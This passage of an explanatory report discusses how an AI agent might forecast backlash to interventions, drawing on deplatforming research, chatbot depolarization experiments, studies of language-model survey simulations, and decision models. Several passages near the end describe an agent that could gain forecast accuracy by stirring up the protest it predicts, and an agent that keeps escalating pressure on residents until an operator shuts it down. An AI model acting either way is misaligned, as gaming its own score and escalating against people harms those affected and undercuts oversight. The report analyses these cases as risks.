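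Harm may not be proportional to the number of posts, though. A few thousand hostile people on a site with no outside moderators may organize harassment they could not have organized on Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues leave open whether a smaller but more toxic community is better than a larger, milder one. They tracked only one new website for each community. Some r/Incels users went to another subreddit, r/Braincels, so the figures exclude part of the displacement.

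How long the extra toxicity is likely to last depends on its cause. If it comes from anger at Reddit, it should fade with time. The researchers think Reddit's moderation had held toxicity down and the new site lacked it, in which case the effect could last as long as the site does.

Displacement can also happen without hostility. On September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. Many people there who used it for ordinary photographs got around the block by installing a virtual private network (VPN), software that routed their traffic through another country. The VPN also gave them access to every other blocked site, and many soon joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. Some began to discuss the protests and follow activists, although they had shown no earlier interest in politics.

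Fewer people in China used Instagram after the block, so the censors achieved their direct aim. But the block also led many people to learn how to evade all the censors' other blocks. Political scientists call this a gateway effect. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes people curious about it. A model that predicted only anger would have missed the gateway effect, because people were acting from habit. An agent would have had to predict what people would do to keep using something they liked, and what else that would let them do.

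### The removals after January 6

On January 8, 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Twitter suspended Donald Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe and colleagues (2024) followed a panel of more than 500,000 active users and found that less misinformation circulated afterward. In *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, Miller and Hendrix (2024) attribute part of the reduction to users Twitter had not suspended. Followers of the suspended accounts no longer had those accounts' posts to share, and some other users who regularly spread false claims left voluntarily.

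McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate the size of the effect, because the attack and the news coverage of it also changed what people posted. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the research on Reddit migrations, told Miller and Hendrix that the method was strong but gave an incomplete picture, since users who left might have spread more misinformation on other platforms.

Buntain and Snegovaya looked for a different reaction, a widening gap between the liberals and conservatives who stayed. They had surveyed Twitter users around the 2020 election, and each user had reported how liberal or conservative they were. For 793 of these users, Buntain and Snegovaya scored the political lean of the news sites each user linked to each day in 2020 and 2021. They compared the changes with those among Reddit users who had shared similar news in 2020.

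Immediately after the removals, liberals' and conservatives' links on Twitter moved further apart, and the links as a whole became more extreme. Buntain and Snegovaya compare the jump to switching from the Washington Post to the more liberal HuffPost. On Reddit, links became less extreme. The Twitter links then grew more moderate, and the researchers estimate that extremity returned to its earlier level within a few weeks. The gap between liberals and conservatives also seemed to narrow, but that change was not statistically significant.

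The researchers do not claim that the removals caused the jump. If the removals did cause it, the backlash was at least partly temporary. An agent that checked for polarization after three days would have judged the policy much more harshly than one that checked after six months.

These findings exclude people who left Twitter. Of the 1,778 accounts the researchers originally collected, 443 were inactive or gone by April 2022, and these belonged disproportionately to conservatives. Buntain and Snegovaya found little sign that users had migrated to Gab, BitChute or Parler, three sites with looser rules. After the removals, 23 accounts linked to those sites, compared with 16 before. But this count could miss people who moved, because they had little reason to keep posting links on Twitter.

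Displacement can also happen within a platform. In December 2020 Twitter began removing false claims about COVID vaccines, and in March 2021 it introduced a five-strike system for repeat offenders, ending in suspension. In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022 and grouped accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom.

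The best-known American vaccine skeptics, who were the most likely targets, produced a smaller share of the tweets than expected from earlier trends, but other skeptical communities grew. The combined share of all the skeptical communities rose from about 25% of the tweets before the policies to about 60% by the end of 2022. Over the same period, their tweets went from roughly one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200. The researchers blame Twitter's design, which let anyone retweet anyone, so users could easily find another route to a message when the company blocked one.

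These figures are better evidence that the policies failed to contain vaccine skepticism than that they strengthened it. During the same months, vaccines reached the public and governments introduced mandates, which gave skeptics much more to post about. Their share might have grown faster if Twitter had removed nothing. Broniatowski and colleagues avoid causal language for this reason.

Broniatowski and colleagues also studied the January 2021 suspensions and reached a gloomier conclusion than McCabe and colleagues. The targeted communities tweeted less about vaccines, but their tweets spread further and linked to worse sources. Both results can be true, because McCabe's panel covered misinformation in general and ended in February 2021, while Broniatowski's study covered vaccines and continued for almost two more years. Removing accounts may reduce misinformation at first and then lose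 its effect as other accounts take over.

### Choosing what to measure

In each of these cases, how successful the intervention looks depends on how widely its effects are measured. Reddit's bans look like a clear success on Reddit, but only a partial one when the new websites are included. Twitter's vaccine policy worked against the accounts it targeted, but the wider community they belonged to kept growing.

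Before acting, a moderation agent should therefore decide where it will measure the effects. Otherwise, it may count only the places that improved. Suppose an agent on a gardening forum is considering closing a section where members trade insults. It can count insults in the other sections and the number of members who leave. If those members announce a new public forum, it can count insults there too. It cannot follow them into private chats, so it should report how many disappeared and treat their later behavior as unknown rather than counting it as a success.

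Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a ban stops a community from growing, so an earlier ban leaves fewer people to move to another platform. But an agent that acts early has less evidence that a community is harmful, and it will close some communities that would have caused no trouble.

### Conversations with an AI

Two experiments published in 2026 tested whether AI chatbots could reduce hostility by talking to people rather than removing them.

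*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis that political conversations change people's feelings most when the other person defies expectations. In September 2025, the researchers asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and describe their position. A GPT-4.1 chatbot then discussed the issue with them in up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot presented itself as a supporter of the participant's party or of the other party, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant.

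The control was a chatbot that shared the participant's party and agreed with them. Relative to this control, a chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant reduced affective polarization by 5.3 points, mostly through warmer feelings toward the other party. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly because people felt colder toward their own side. Affective polarization averaged 47.5 points before the conversation. Both chatbots also led people to think the parties were closer on the issue, but neither changed people's own positions.

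Talking to an agreeable chatbot from one's own party may increase polarization, so part of the apparent benefit may come from avoiding that increase. Participants also found the conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying, so they might not choose to have them.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again, and almost all the differences had disappeared. However, people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own position than the comparison group did. If a campaign had used this version to calm partisan hostility, the benefit would have disappeared within about a month, but this possibly unwanted side effect would have remained.

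In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue about a political issue. Most argued with a chatbot, either for their own view or against it, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Teachers often ask students to argue against their own position to make them more open-minded, so the researchers expected that arguing against one's own view would work better than defending it with a chatbot too.

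People who defended their own view while the chatbot opposed it showed a larger drop in affective polarization than people who argued against their own view. Their drop was about 0.3 standard deviations from before the conversation to just after. The chatbot's advantage over writing an essay in defense of one's own view narrowly missed statistical significance, which is unsurprising with so few essay writers. For people arguing against their own view, the chatbot was no better than the essay.

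In the experiment, people who defended their view against the chatbot also ended up about a third of a standard deviation less supportive of democratic norms than those who defended it in an essay. Warmer feelings toward opponents did not bring greater support for those norms.

Zhu and colleagues brought participants back after two weeks to argue about a new issue. By then, people who had argued against their own view had become slightly better at seeing other perspectives, though the researchers had not planned this analysis. People who had defended their own view improved on that measure during the first session but not the second. Neither group showed a significant gain over the whole experiment.

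## Predictability: how well people and AI models foresee reactions

The studies discussed so far measured reactions after they happened, while an agent has to forecast them. A reaction model is useful only if its forecasts are more accurate than those based on the base rate alone. Researchers have rarely tested forecasts of backlash itself, but they have often asked people, and more recently language models, to predict how an intervention will change opinions or behavior.

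### Human forecasters

Political campaigns pay consultants to judge how voters will react to a message. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested that judgment using 172 messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues. One message, for example, argued for legalizing cannabis by citing a poll that showed 66% support. A survey experiment with 23,167 participants measured each message's effect (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). The treatment groups read messages on three issues and the control group read none, so the experiment could detect messages that put people off.

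The researchers then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects. Of the practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated the messages' effects, but after the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Experience and knowledge of the issue did not improve predictions either.

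One likely reason is that messages differ little in their effects. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 617 advertisements that US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The differences in persuasiveness were small, though large enough to matter to a campaign, and common theories of persuasion predicted them poorly. An agent choosing between five drafts of the same appeal has a similar task.

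Forecasters did somewhat better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages promoting masks would affect Republicans and Democrats separately. Their predictions correlated with the real effects, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. But all three groups overestimated how persuasive the messages would be, like the activists who expected extreme tactics to win support. Their predictions were less accurate for Democrats, partly because the messages had no effect on Democrats.

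### Language models as forecasters

A language model can forecast an experiment's results by simulating its participants. Researchers describe a person to the model, show it what a participant would read, and ask it to answer the survey questions as that person. They repeat this for many people, with and without the intervention. The difference between the two average answers is the predicted effect.

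In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments, all with nationally representative US samples. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters.

Nature published a revised version in 2026 as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. Across 469 effects and 119,330 participants, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts. Averaging cancels out much of the individual error, so this is compatible with the poor individual guesses in Broockman's study. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the actual results in a second set of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions against the same outcome, but the correlations were still comparable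 to those for averaged expert forecasts. GPT-4 also systematically overestimated effect sizes.

A model's predictions can correlate highly with actual effects and still fail to identify backlash. Suppose three messages change support by −1, 0 and +1 points, and a model predicts +1, +2 and +3. The correlation is perfect and the messages are ranked correctly, but the model predicts that the first message will raise support when it actually lowers it.

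A prediction can also come close to the size of an effect without showing much skill. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalyzed GPT-4's predictions for 156 of the comparisons in the 70 experiments. They counted a prediction as a match if they could be statistically confident that it was within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58. Predicting no effect every time would have matched 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58, because so many of the real effects were small.

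GPT-4's predictions still contained information about the interventions' effects. It matched 16 of the 84 comparisons on which the forecast of no effect failed, while equally noisy predictions that ignored the interventions would have matched between one and two. The squared error of GPT-4's predictions was 10% lower than that of forecasting no effect, and 66% lower after Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies.

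The correction probably has to be specific to the model. Shao and colleagues also had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, simulate two experiments that told people how widely others shared their concern about climate change. An index of real participants' beliefs about this social norm moved by 0.351 standard deviations, but the simulated participants' beliefs moved by only 0.065. Scaling down Sonnet's predictions to correct for GPT-4's exaggeration would have made this error worse.

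### Realistic answers and wrong effects

When nobody knows the true effect of an intervention, developers often check a simulation by comparing its answers with real people's, which can be misleading. Suppose average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 without a message and 62 with it. A simulation that gives 61 in both cases is only one point off each time but shows no effect. Another that gives 50 and 52 correctly predicts the two-point increase, even though each answer is ten points too low.

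In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy in the same simulations. Their main data came from an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries that tested how 11 interventions affected belief in climate change, support for climate policy and environmental action. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated each participant from a profile. The researchers compared these models with two ordinary regressions trained on human data.

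The models' simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100 on average, only slightly worse than the regressions' 23 to 24. But their predicted effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the effects was only 0.10. There was also no consistent relationship between the two in two other experiments, in 12 and 27 countries.

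Choosing a prompt for realism could make the forecasts worse. Giving the models examples of similar people's answers produced the most realistic responses, but it increased the error in predicted effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Asking the models to reason through a psychological theory reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but a developer who looked only at realism would not reliably have chosen that prompt.

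The models were worst at predicting action, and they linked it too closely to attitudes. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 in real people and 0.39 in simulated ones. When Li and Ji reversed the argument of a message, the predicted attitudes generally shifted in the expected direction, but predicted action did not change consistently. An agent relying on such a model might therefore expect too many boycotts and protests from people who dislike an intervention. All three models were small and cheap, however, and stronger ones may separate attitudes from action better.

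Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested forecasts of behavior using vaccination records from two COVID trials, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. They reserved most of the participants for testing. Among the reserved participants in Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor had raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models that the researchers had trained on related experiments and surveys predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points, the last of which was a false forecast of backlash.

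Training the models on a pilot, a fifth of each trial, made their forecasts much steadier, but the models did no better than simpler methods. In Sweden, the typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for predicting no effect and 1.7 for reusing the pilot's own results. Chance variation among the real participants could alone produce an error of up to 3.5 points, so even this trial of several thousand people was too small to show whether a model had learned anything about the effects.

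### Experiments a model may already know

A model's forecast of a published experiment may be partly recall, because the model may have read about the experiment during training. The interventions an agent plans have no published results to recall, so accuracy on published experiments can overstate how well the model will predict reactions to new interventions.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 published field experiments. Accuracy was lower when the experiments concerned ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, subjects on which an agent would particularly need to foresee hostility.

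Researchers can reduce the risk that a model is just remembering results by testing it on experiments made public after its training data ended. In the Nature paper, GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the results of such experiments, which is good evidence that it was not relying only on memory. It may still have learned from similar earlier experiments, but an agent can legitimately use that kind of knowledge.

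Recall is harder to rule out in the vaccination trials. Without extra training, GPT-4o estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points. This matched the published estimate for the whole trial, whereas the effect among the participants held back for testing was 4.7. The two figures are close enough that the match could be a coincidence. A model may also fail to reproduce a study that was in its training data. OLMo 2, an open model, was trained on data that included the Swedish trial but did not reproduce its results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognized one of the climate experiments in all 20 of Shao and colleagues' checks but failed to recall the figure that participants had been given.

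Published research can also mislead a model. A model that gives too much weight to Nyhan and Reifler's famous 2010 study, for example, will predict backfire effects that later experiments mostly failed to find.

### Why backlash is harder to predict than an average effect

As with the climate consensus messages, a positive average can hide people who move the wrong way. If 80% of people move by +0.05 standard deviations and the other 20% by −0.10, the average is +0.02. An agent that predicts +0.02 gets the average exactly right but misses the harm to one person in five, because it would make the same forecast if everyone moved by +0.02.

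A simple experiment would need about 1,570 people from the affected group in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the −0.10 reaction at the usual level of significance. Researchers recruiting from the whole population would need nearly 16,000 participants in total, and they would have to know in advance which group to examine. Few experiments are this large, so models have few reliable examples of subgroup backlash to learn from.

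Language models seem to predict averages better than they predict differences between people. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Backlash in one subgroup is an interaction, because the intervention's effect depends on who receives it.

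In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of effect in three experiments on foreign policy decisions. The original participants had decided alone (760 people), in groups of equals (406 groups), or in groups where a leader made the final choice after hearing from advisers (365 groups). The first experiment described a choice in terms of either lives lost or lives saved. The second varied the number of deaths in a military incident and asked participants whether the incident was deliberate. The third varied who had proposed an agreement.

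The researchers gave GPT-4o the participants' profiles and had simulated groups discuss each problem in a chatroom. For people deciding alone, the simulation led to the same conclusion as the human data in all three experiments, including one with no significant effect. For groups, it got the direction right in five of six comparisons. Researchers could use forecasts like these to choose which experiments to run.

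Zhu and colleagues then checked whether personal characteristics changed the effects in the same way in the simulation as in the human data, for people deciding alone. The two agreed in 91 of 108 comparisons, but in all 91, neither showed a significant difference between people. The simulation missed all six differences that were significant in the human data and produced eleven that were not. Predicting no difference every time would have matched the human results in 102 comparisons. However, with 108 tests, about five should be significant by chance, so most of the six may not have been real, and missing them doesn't prove that GPT-4o overlooks real differences.

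Backlash is also uncommon for many kinds of intervention, so even a good model's warnings can often be wrong. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 interventions provoke backlash. A reaction model correctly flags 40 of those 50, but it also flags 95 of the 950 that don't provoke backlash. Only 40 of its 135 warnings, or about 30%, are correct. An agent that treated every warning as certain would usually be wrong, but the warnings are still informative because they raise the estimated chance of backlash from 5% to about 30%.

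Finally, a reaction may come long after the intervention and depend on a few people's decisions, as the campaign against the Iowa justices did. It can also depend on media coverage. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why firing up the base can backfire in political campaigns* describes research which found that speeches aimed at loyal supporters can put off undecided voters when the speeches are widely reported. To predict this reaction, an agent has to forecast what journalists will do as well as how listeners will feel. A simulation in which people read a message and immediately answer a survey leaves out both the delay and the journalists.

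### How simulated people differ from real ones

Simulated people tend to be too similar to one another. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey for Singapore and found that the simulated answers varied less on every question. Their standard deviation averaged only 23% to 24% of that of the real answers. The models did better on homosexuality, a well-known moral controversy in Singapore, where the figure was about two-thirds or more.

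If simulated opinions vary less than real ones, an agent relying on them would usually underestimate backlash, because strong objections come from people far from the average. Suppose real opinions follow a bell curve, and people protest if their support is at least 1.5 of its standard deviations below the mean. About 7 in 100 real people would protest. If the simulated opinions have the same mean but only 24% of the spread, practically no simulated people would protest at that same threshold.

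A simulated population can match the spread of real answers to each question but not how those answers combine in individual people. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reports that no model tested covered the range of real respondents as well as a human sample did, and that checking one question at a time does not reveal this. For example, a simulated population might contain the right share of vaccinated people and the right share who oppose mandates, but too few people in both groups. An agent relying on it would underestimate how many people comply with a mandate but resent it.

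Models also rely on stereotypes. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested two models on 42 questions from a survey of 30 European countries. Averaging the answers from neighboring countries gave a better estimate of a country's opinions than the models did. An agent relying on stereotypes may expect too much hostility from groups with a reputation for resistance and too little from everyone else.

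Simulated conversations have further problems. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models simulate chatroom conversations and compared them with human ones. The simulated people were more positive, repeated one another more, and stuck to topics raised early on. The researchers suggest that training contributes to this, because people who rate models' answers prefer a positive tone.

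If simulated people are too agreeable, an agent would underestimate anger, and if they are too similar, it would miss polarization. Their tendency to stay on one topic could lead the agent to either underestimate or overestimate backlash. A simulated discussion that starts politely may never reach the grievance that real people would raise later, while one that starts with a complaint may dwell on it too long. The gap between simulated and human discussions could be wider in an actual dispute, since the human conversations used for comparison were mostly friendly chats between strangers.

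The characters the models generated also had a different mix of occupations from the real workforce. Professionals make up 10.4% of the world's workforce but between 26.6% and 62.2% of the characters, depending on the model. Workers in farming, fishery and elementary occupations make up 40.2% of the workforce but at most 6.4% of the characters. An agent that used these characters to forecast reactions to a fuel tax could leave out many of the people who would find it hardest to pay. Giving the models a realistic list of occupations would correct the mix but would not change the characters' tone.

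Other distortions can exaggerate backlash. If a model overestimates effects in general, as GPT-4 did, it will overestimate a negative effect whenever it predicts its direction correctly. So an agent can't correct its forecasts just by adding a fixed amount of hostility to them.

Better information about the people concerned can improve predictions. In *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents*, Xia, Horian and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate 1,068 Dutch tenants' answers to questions about energy-saving renovations. The models were more accurate when the tenants' profiles included worries such as higher rent, disruption and distrust. The study tested predictions of survey answers, not of tenants' reactions to an actual renovation.

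In Batistoni and colleagues' study, training on the pilot helped the language models predict which individuals would get vaccinated in Sweden, where participants had answered questions about their attitudes to vaccines, but not in Ghana, where the profiles lacked those questions. In Sweden, a simple regression on four of the attitude questions was about as accurate as the language models. An agent that can survey the people it is about to affect may therefore learn more by asking them a few direct questions than by simulating them.

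## Planning with a reaction model: the decision problem

An agent that has surveyed or simulated the people it is about to affect still has to use the answers to choose what to do. Suppose a town asks an AI agent to get more households to separate their food waste. The agent could send forceful letters saying that residents must sort their waste and that inspectors will check the bins. It could instead send plain letters explaining how sorting works and why the town wants it, or it could send nothing.

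### A rule for choosing

This choice is a game in two stages: the agent acts, then residents see the action and respond. Economists call this a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analyzed a firm that sets its output before its rival does. The leader works backward, predicting how the follower would respond to each option and then picking the option that is best given that response.

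The agent can't be sure of the response, so it needs probabilities. If an option has intended benefit *B*, and backlash with probability *p* would cost *C*, the option's value is

*V* = *B* − *p* × *C*

and the agent should choose the option with the highest value. The cost includes any part of the benefit that the backlash would destroy.

One point stands for 100 households that sort their waste for a year. The forceful letters would recruit 1,000 households, but they might also lead residents to organize against the scheme, and then 4,000 households that already sort would stop.

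| Option | Intended benefit | Chance of backlash | Cost of backlash | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forceful letters | 10 | 0.30 | 40 | −2 |
| Plain letters | 6 | 0.05 | 40 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that didn't anticipate backlash would compare only the benefits and send the forceful letters, which on average are worse than sending nothing. It might not notice the mistake for a while, because in seven towns out of ten the forceful letters would gain 10 points and provoke nobody.

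Using a single loss figure for all backlash can hide the most important risk. Suppose the 0.30 chance of backlash consists of a 0.25 chance of mild complaints, with a loss of 20 points, and a 0.05 chance of a court case, with a loss of 140. The expected loss is still 12 points (5 + 7), but more than half of it comes from the court case. An agent that forecast only the complaints would value the forceful letters at 5 points and wrongly prefer them to the plain ones.

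The rule also assumes that gains and losses average out, which is reasonable for an agent that writes to hundreds of towns. But a single town might have to abandon the scheme if it lost 4,000 households, so its council could reasonably give that loss more weight than the rule does.

### What a wrong forecast costs

If the true chance of backlash from the forceful letters is 0.10, they are worth 6 points. An agent that believes the chance is 0.30 will send the plain letters and get 4, losing 2 points through excess caution. The opposite mistake is worse, because an agent that believes the chance is 0.10 when it is 0.30 will send the forceful letters and get −2 instead of 4, a loss of 6 points.

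The two kinds of letter are equally good when 10 − 40*p* = 4, which gives a break-even chance of 0.15. The agent only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 0.15, so it would send the plain letters whether its estimate was 0.20 or 0.60. It also needs to compare the forceful letters with the plain ones, not just with sending nothing, because between 0.15 and 0.25 the forceful letters are better than sending nothing but worse than the plain letters.

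With the chances in the table, the forceful letters are the better choice only if a backlash would subtract less than 16 points.

Even a warning that is usually a false alarm can be worth acting on. If it raises the estimated chance of backlash from 0.05 to 0.30, the value of the forceful letters drops from 8 to −2, and the agent should switch to the plain ones.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose the agent will write to many towns, one after another. It thinks the chance of backlash from the forceful letters is either 0.30 everywhere or 0.10 everywhere, and that the two are equally likely. The average chance is 0.20, which gives the forceful letters an expected value of 2. The plain letters have an expected value of 4, so without more information the agent should send those.

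If the agent could learn the true chance first, it would send the plain letters in the bad case and get 4, or the forceful letters in the good case and get 6, for an average of 5. Learning the true chance is therefore worth 1 point per town, before subtracting any loss from running the pilot.

Real pilots are sometimes wrong. If a pilot indicates low risk, and that result has probability *q* of being correct, the forceful letters are worth 6*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 8*q* − 2. This exceeds the plain letters' value of 4 only if *q* is above 0.75. A pilot that is right 75% of the time is worth nothing, because the agent should send the plain letters whatever the result. A pilot that is right 80% of the time, whether the risk is low or high, is worth 0.2 points per town, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.6.

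The pilot also exposes people to the letters it is testing. Suppose the agent sends forceful letters to ten towns and continues with them only if at most one town has a backlash. It would continue about 74% of the time if the true chance of a backlash is 0.10, and about 15% of the time if it is 0.30. This rule adds about 0.29 points to the expected result in each later town. But each pilot town receives letters with an expected value of 2 instead of 4, a total loss of 20 points. The agent would need about 70 more towns to make up that loss.

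Showing both letters to a few hundred residents in a survey would cost much less, but a survey can easily miss organized opposition. Even a trial in real towns can mislead. A national campaign group may ignore ten small towns but fight a scheme that covers the whole country. News of an angry meeting in one pilot town may also turn residents elsewhere against letters they would otherwise have accepted.

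### Forecasts that change what they forecast

So far the chance of backlash has depended on the agent's action, not on its forecast. But forecasts can change outcomes, as Merton noted in 1936. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads officials to take drastic action, which then makes the forecast look wrong. Similarly, if the agent predicts trouble from the forceful letters and sends the plain ones instead, a lack of complaints is not evidence that the prediction was wrong.

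*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this problem. Standard machine learning fits a model to data from a fixed source. In this framework, using the model changes the data, and a model can be good in two ways. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error of all possible models when each is measured on the data that its own use produces.

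A version of their coin-flip example shows the difference. Suppose a local newspaper prints the agent's forecast of whether residents will protest. If the paper printed 50%, the true chance would be 70%, and each 10 points added to the forecast raises the true chance by 2 points. A forecast of 70% therefore makes the true chance 74%. If the agent corrects its forecast to 74%, the true chance becomes 74.8%. With more corrections, the forecast and the true chance converge at 75%, which is the stable forecast.

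The forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, even though a protest follows that forecast only about 77% of the time. Exaggerating the chance of a protest makes one more likely, and an event that is closer to certain is easier to predict. The gain in accuracy is small (an error of 0.183 instead of 0.188), but an agent rewarded only for accurate forecasts would have a reason to stir up the protest it was forecasting.

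A calibration check, which compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies, would show that the 83% forecast is wrong. The stable forecast would pass because it is exactly right, even though it makes a protest five points more likely than a printed forecast of 50% would. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes the general problem that predictors can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no practical test can distinguish from what happened. A good forecasting record is therefore not enough to show that the forecasts did no harm.

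Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts. An agent that expects a backlash sends plain letters, and no backlash follows. It concludes that there is no risk and sends forceful letters, which provoke a backlash and make it expect another, so its forecasts keep alternating.

The solution is to make a separate forecast for each option and score only the forecast for the letters the agent actually sent. This still leaves a bias toward caution. An agent that underestimates the risk of the forceful letters will send them and soon find out, but one that overestimates it will never send them and so never get the evidence to correct its error. Occasional small trials of the option it avoids would help, though they have the drawbacks of any pilot.

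Performative prediction is closely connected to Stackelberg games. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank uses a model to decide who is creditworthy, and applicants then change what they can, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. The performatively optimal model is the one a Stackelberg leader would choose, because it accounts for the applicants' adjustments in advance. A bank that only retrains on each year's applicants is always responding to the previous round.

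Retraining ends up close to the leader's choice under certain mathematical conditions, including that people's responses are not too sensitive to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which methods that search for a stable model converge to the one with the highest error. So an agent can't always rely on learning from past reactions instead of anticipating new ones.

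### When each side responds to the other

The exchange of letters and complaints may continue for many rounds. Let *x* be the pressure the agent applies and *r* the residents' resistance, each measured on a scale that starts at 0. Suppose residents resist a little anyway, and more under pressure, while the agent meets resistance with more pressure:

*r* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*

*x* = 0.2 + 0.8*r*

MJ Rathbun's instruction "Don't stand down" could easily produce behavior like that in the second equation. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson used similar equations to describe arms races.

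If the agent begins with a pressure of 0.2, resistance is 0.2. The agent then raises the pressure to 0.36, and resistance rises to 0.28. When the agent raises the pressure again to 0.42, resistance rises to 0.31. Each rise is 0.4 times the previous one, because the two slopes multiply to 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8). The rises therefore shrink quickly, and resistance settles near *r* = 0.33 and pressure near *x* = 0.47.

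If the product of the slopes is greater than 1, resistance rises by more each round. Suppose residents are angrier and their slope is 1.5, so that the product is 1.2. Resistance goes from 0.40 to 0.88 to 1.46, and each rise is 1.2 times the one before. The equations have no limit, so in practice resistance keeps rising until something outside them stops it, such as an operator shutting down the agent. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles under a condition of the same form, in which the sensitivity of people's responses, multiplied by how strongly the model adjusts to them, is less than 1.

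The agent controls only its own slope. If it kept the pressure at 0.2 whatever residents did, resistance would stay at 0.2 instead of rising to 0.33. With the angrier residents, it could prevent a runaway spiral by keeping its slope below about 0.67.

The agent has to estimate the residents' slope, which may grow as the dispute goes on. The psychologist Robert Wicklund suggested in 1974 that reactance builds up, so that people who already feel it react more strongly to the next restriction. *The reactive spiral*, which reports an experiment with 130 people, says this idea had long been proposed but never investigated. An agent that estimated the slope from residents' response to its first letter could therefore underestimate their reaction to the third. The safer choice is for the agent not to answer resistance with more pressure until it knows more.

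### People who do more than weigh costs

To estimate the chance of backlash, an agent needs a theory of how people respond. A simple and popular one is that they weigh gains against losses. In the bank example, applicants change their behavior whenever they value a better score more than the effort it takes. If residents did the same, threatening them with a larger fine should always reduce resistance, because resisting would be more expensive.

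In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) tested whether threats and harm work this way. They had Americans read about a confrontation between US and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. In the control version nobody died, and 40% of participants were willing to use military force to back up US claims. In the version where the Chinese attacked, 64% were willing. Participants who read about the attack also accepted higher economic losses, more military casualties and a greater risk of war.

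An attack might increase support for force only because it shows that the opponent is more hostile than people thought. To rule this out, the researchers wrote another version in which the planes flew dangerously close and collided by chance, killing the US pilot. Participants' beliefs about Chinese intentions and capabilities were about the same as in a version where the planes narrowly missed, but they preferred a stronger response. In a further version, the pilot died in a storm on a routine patrol, and the death had no such effect. The loss therefore made people more determined only when it happened in a confrontation.

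The researchers' explanation is that coercion increases what people lose by giving in as well as what they lose by resisting, because those who back down lose honor or a reputation for firmness. Suppose that a residents' association would lose 4 units by accepting the waste scheme and 6 by fighting it, so it accepts. The agent then threatens a fine that raises the loss from fighting to 8. If giving in to a public threat would also lose the association 5 units of standing, its loss from accepting rises to 9, and it fights. An agent that counted only the fine would predict that the association would still accept.

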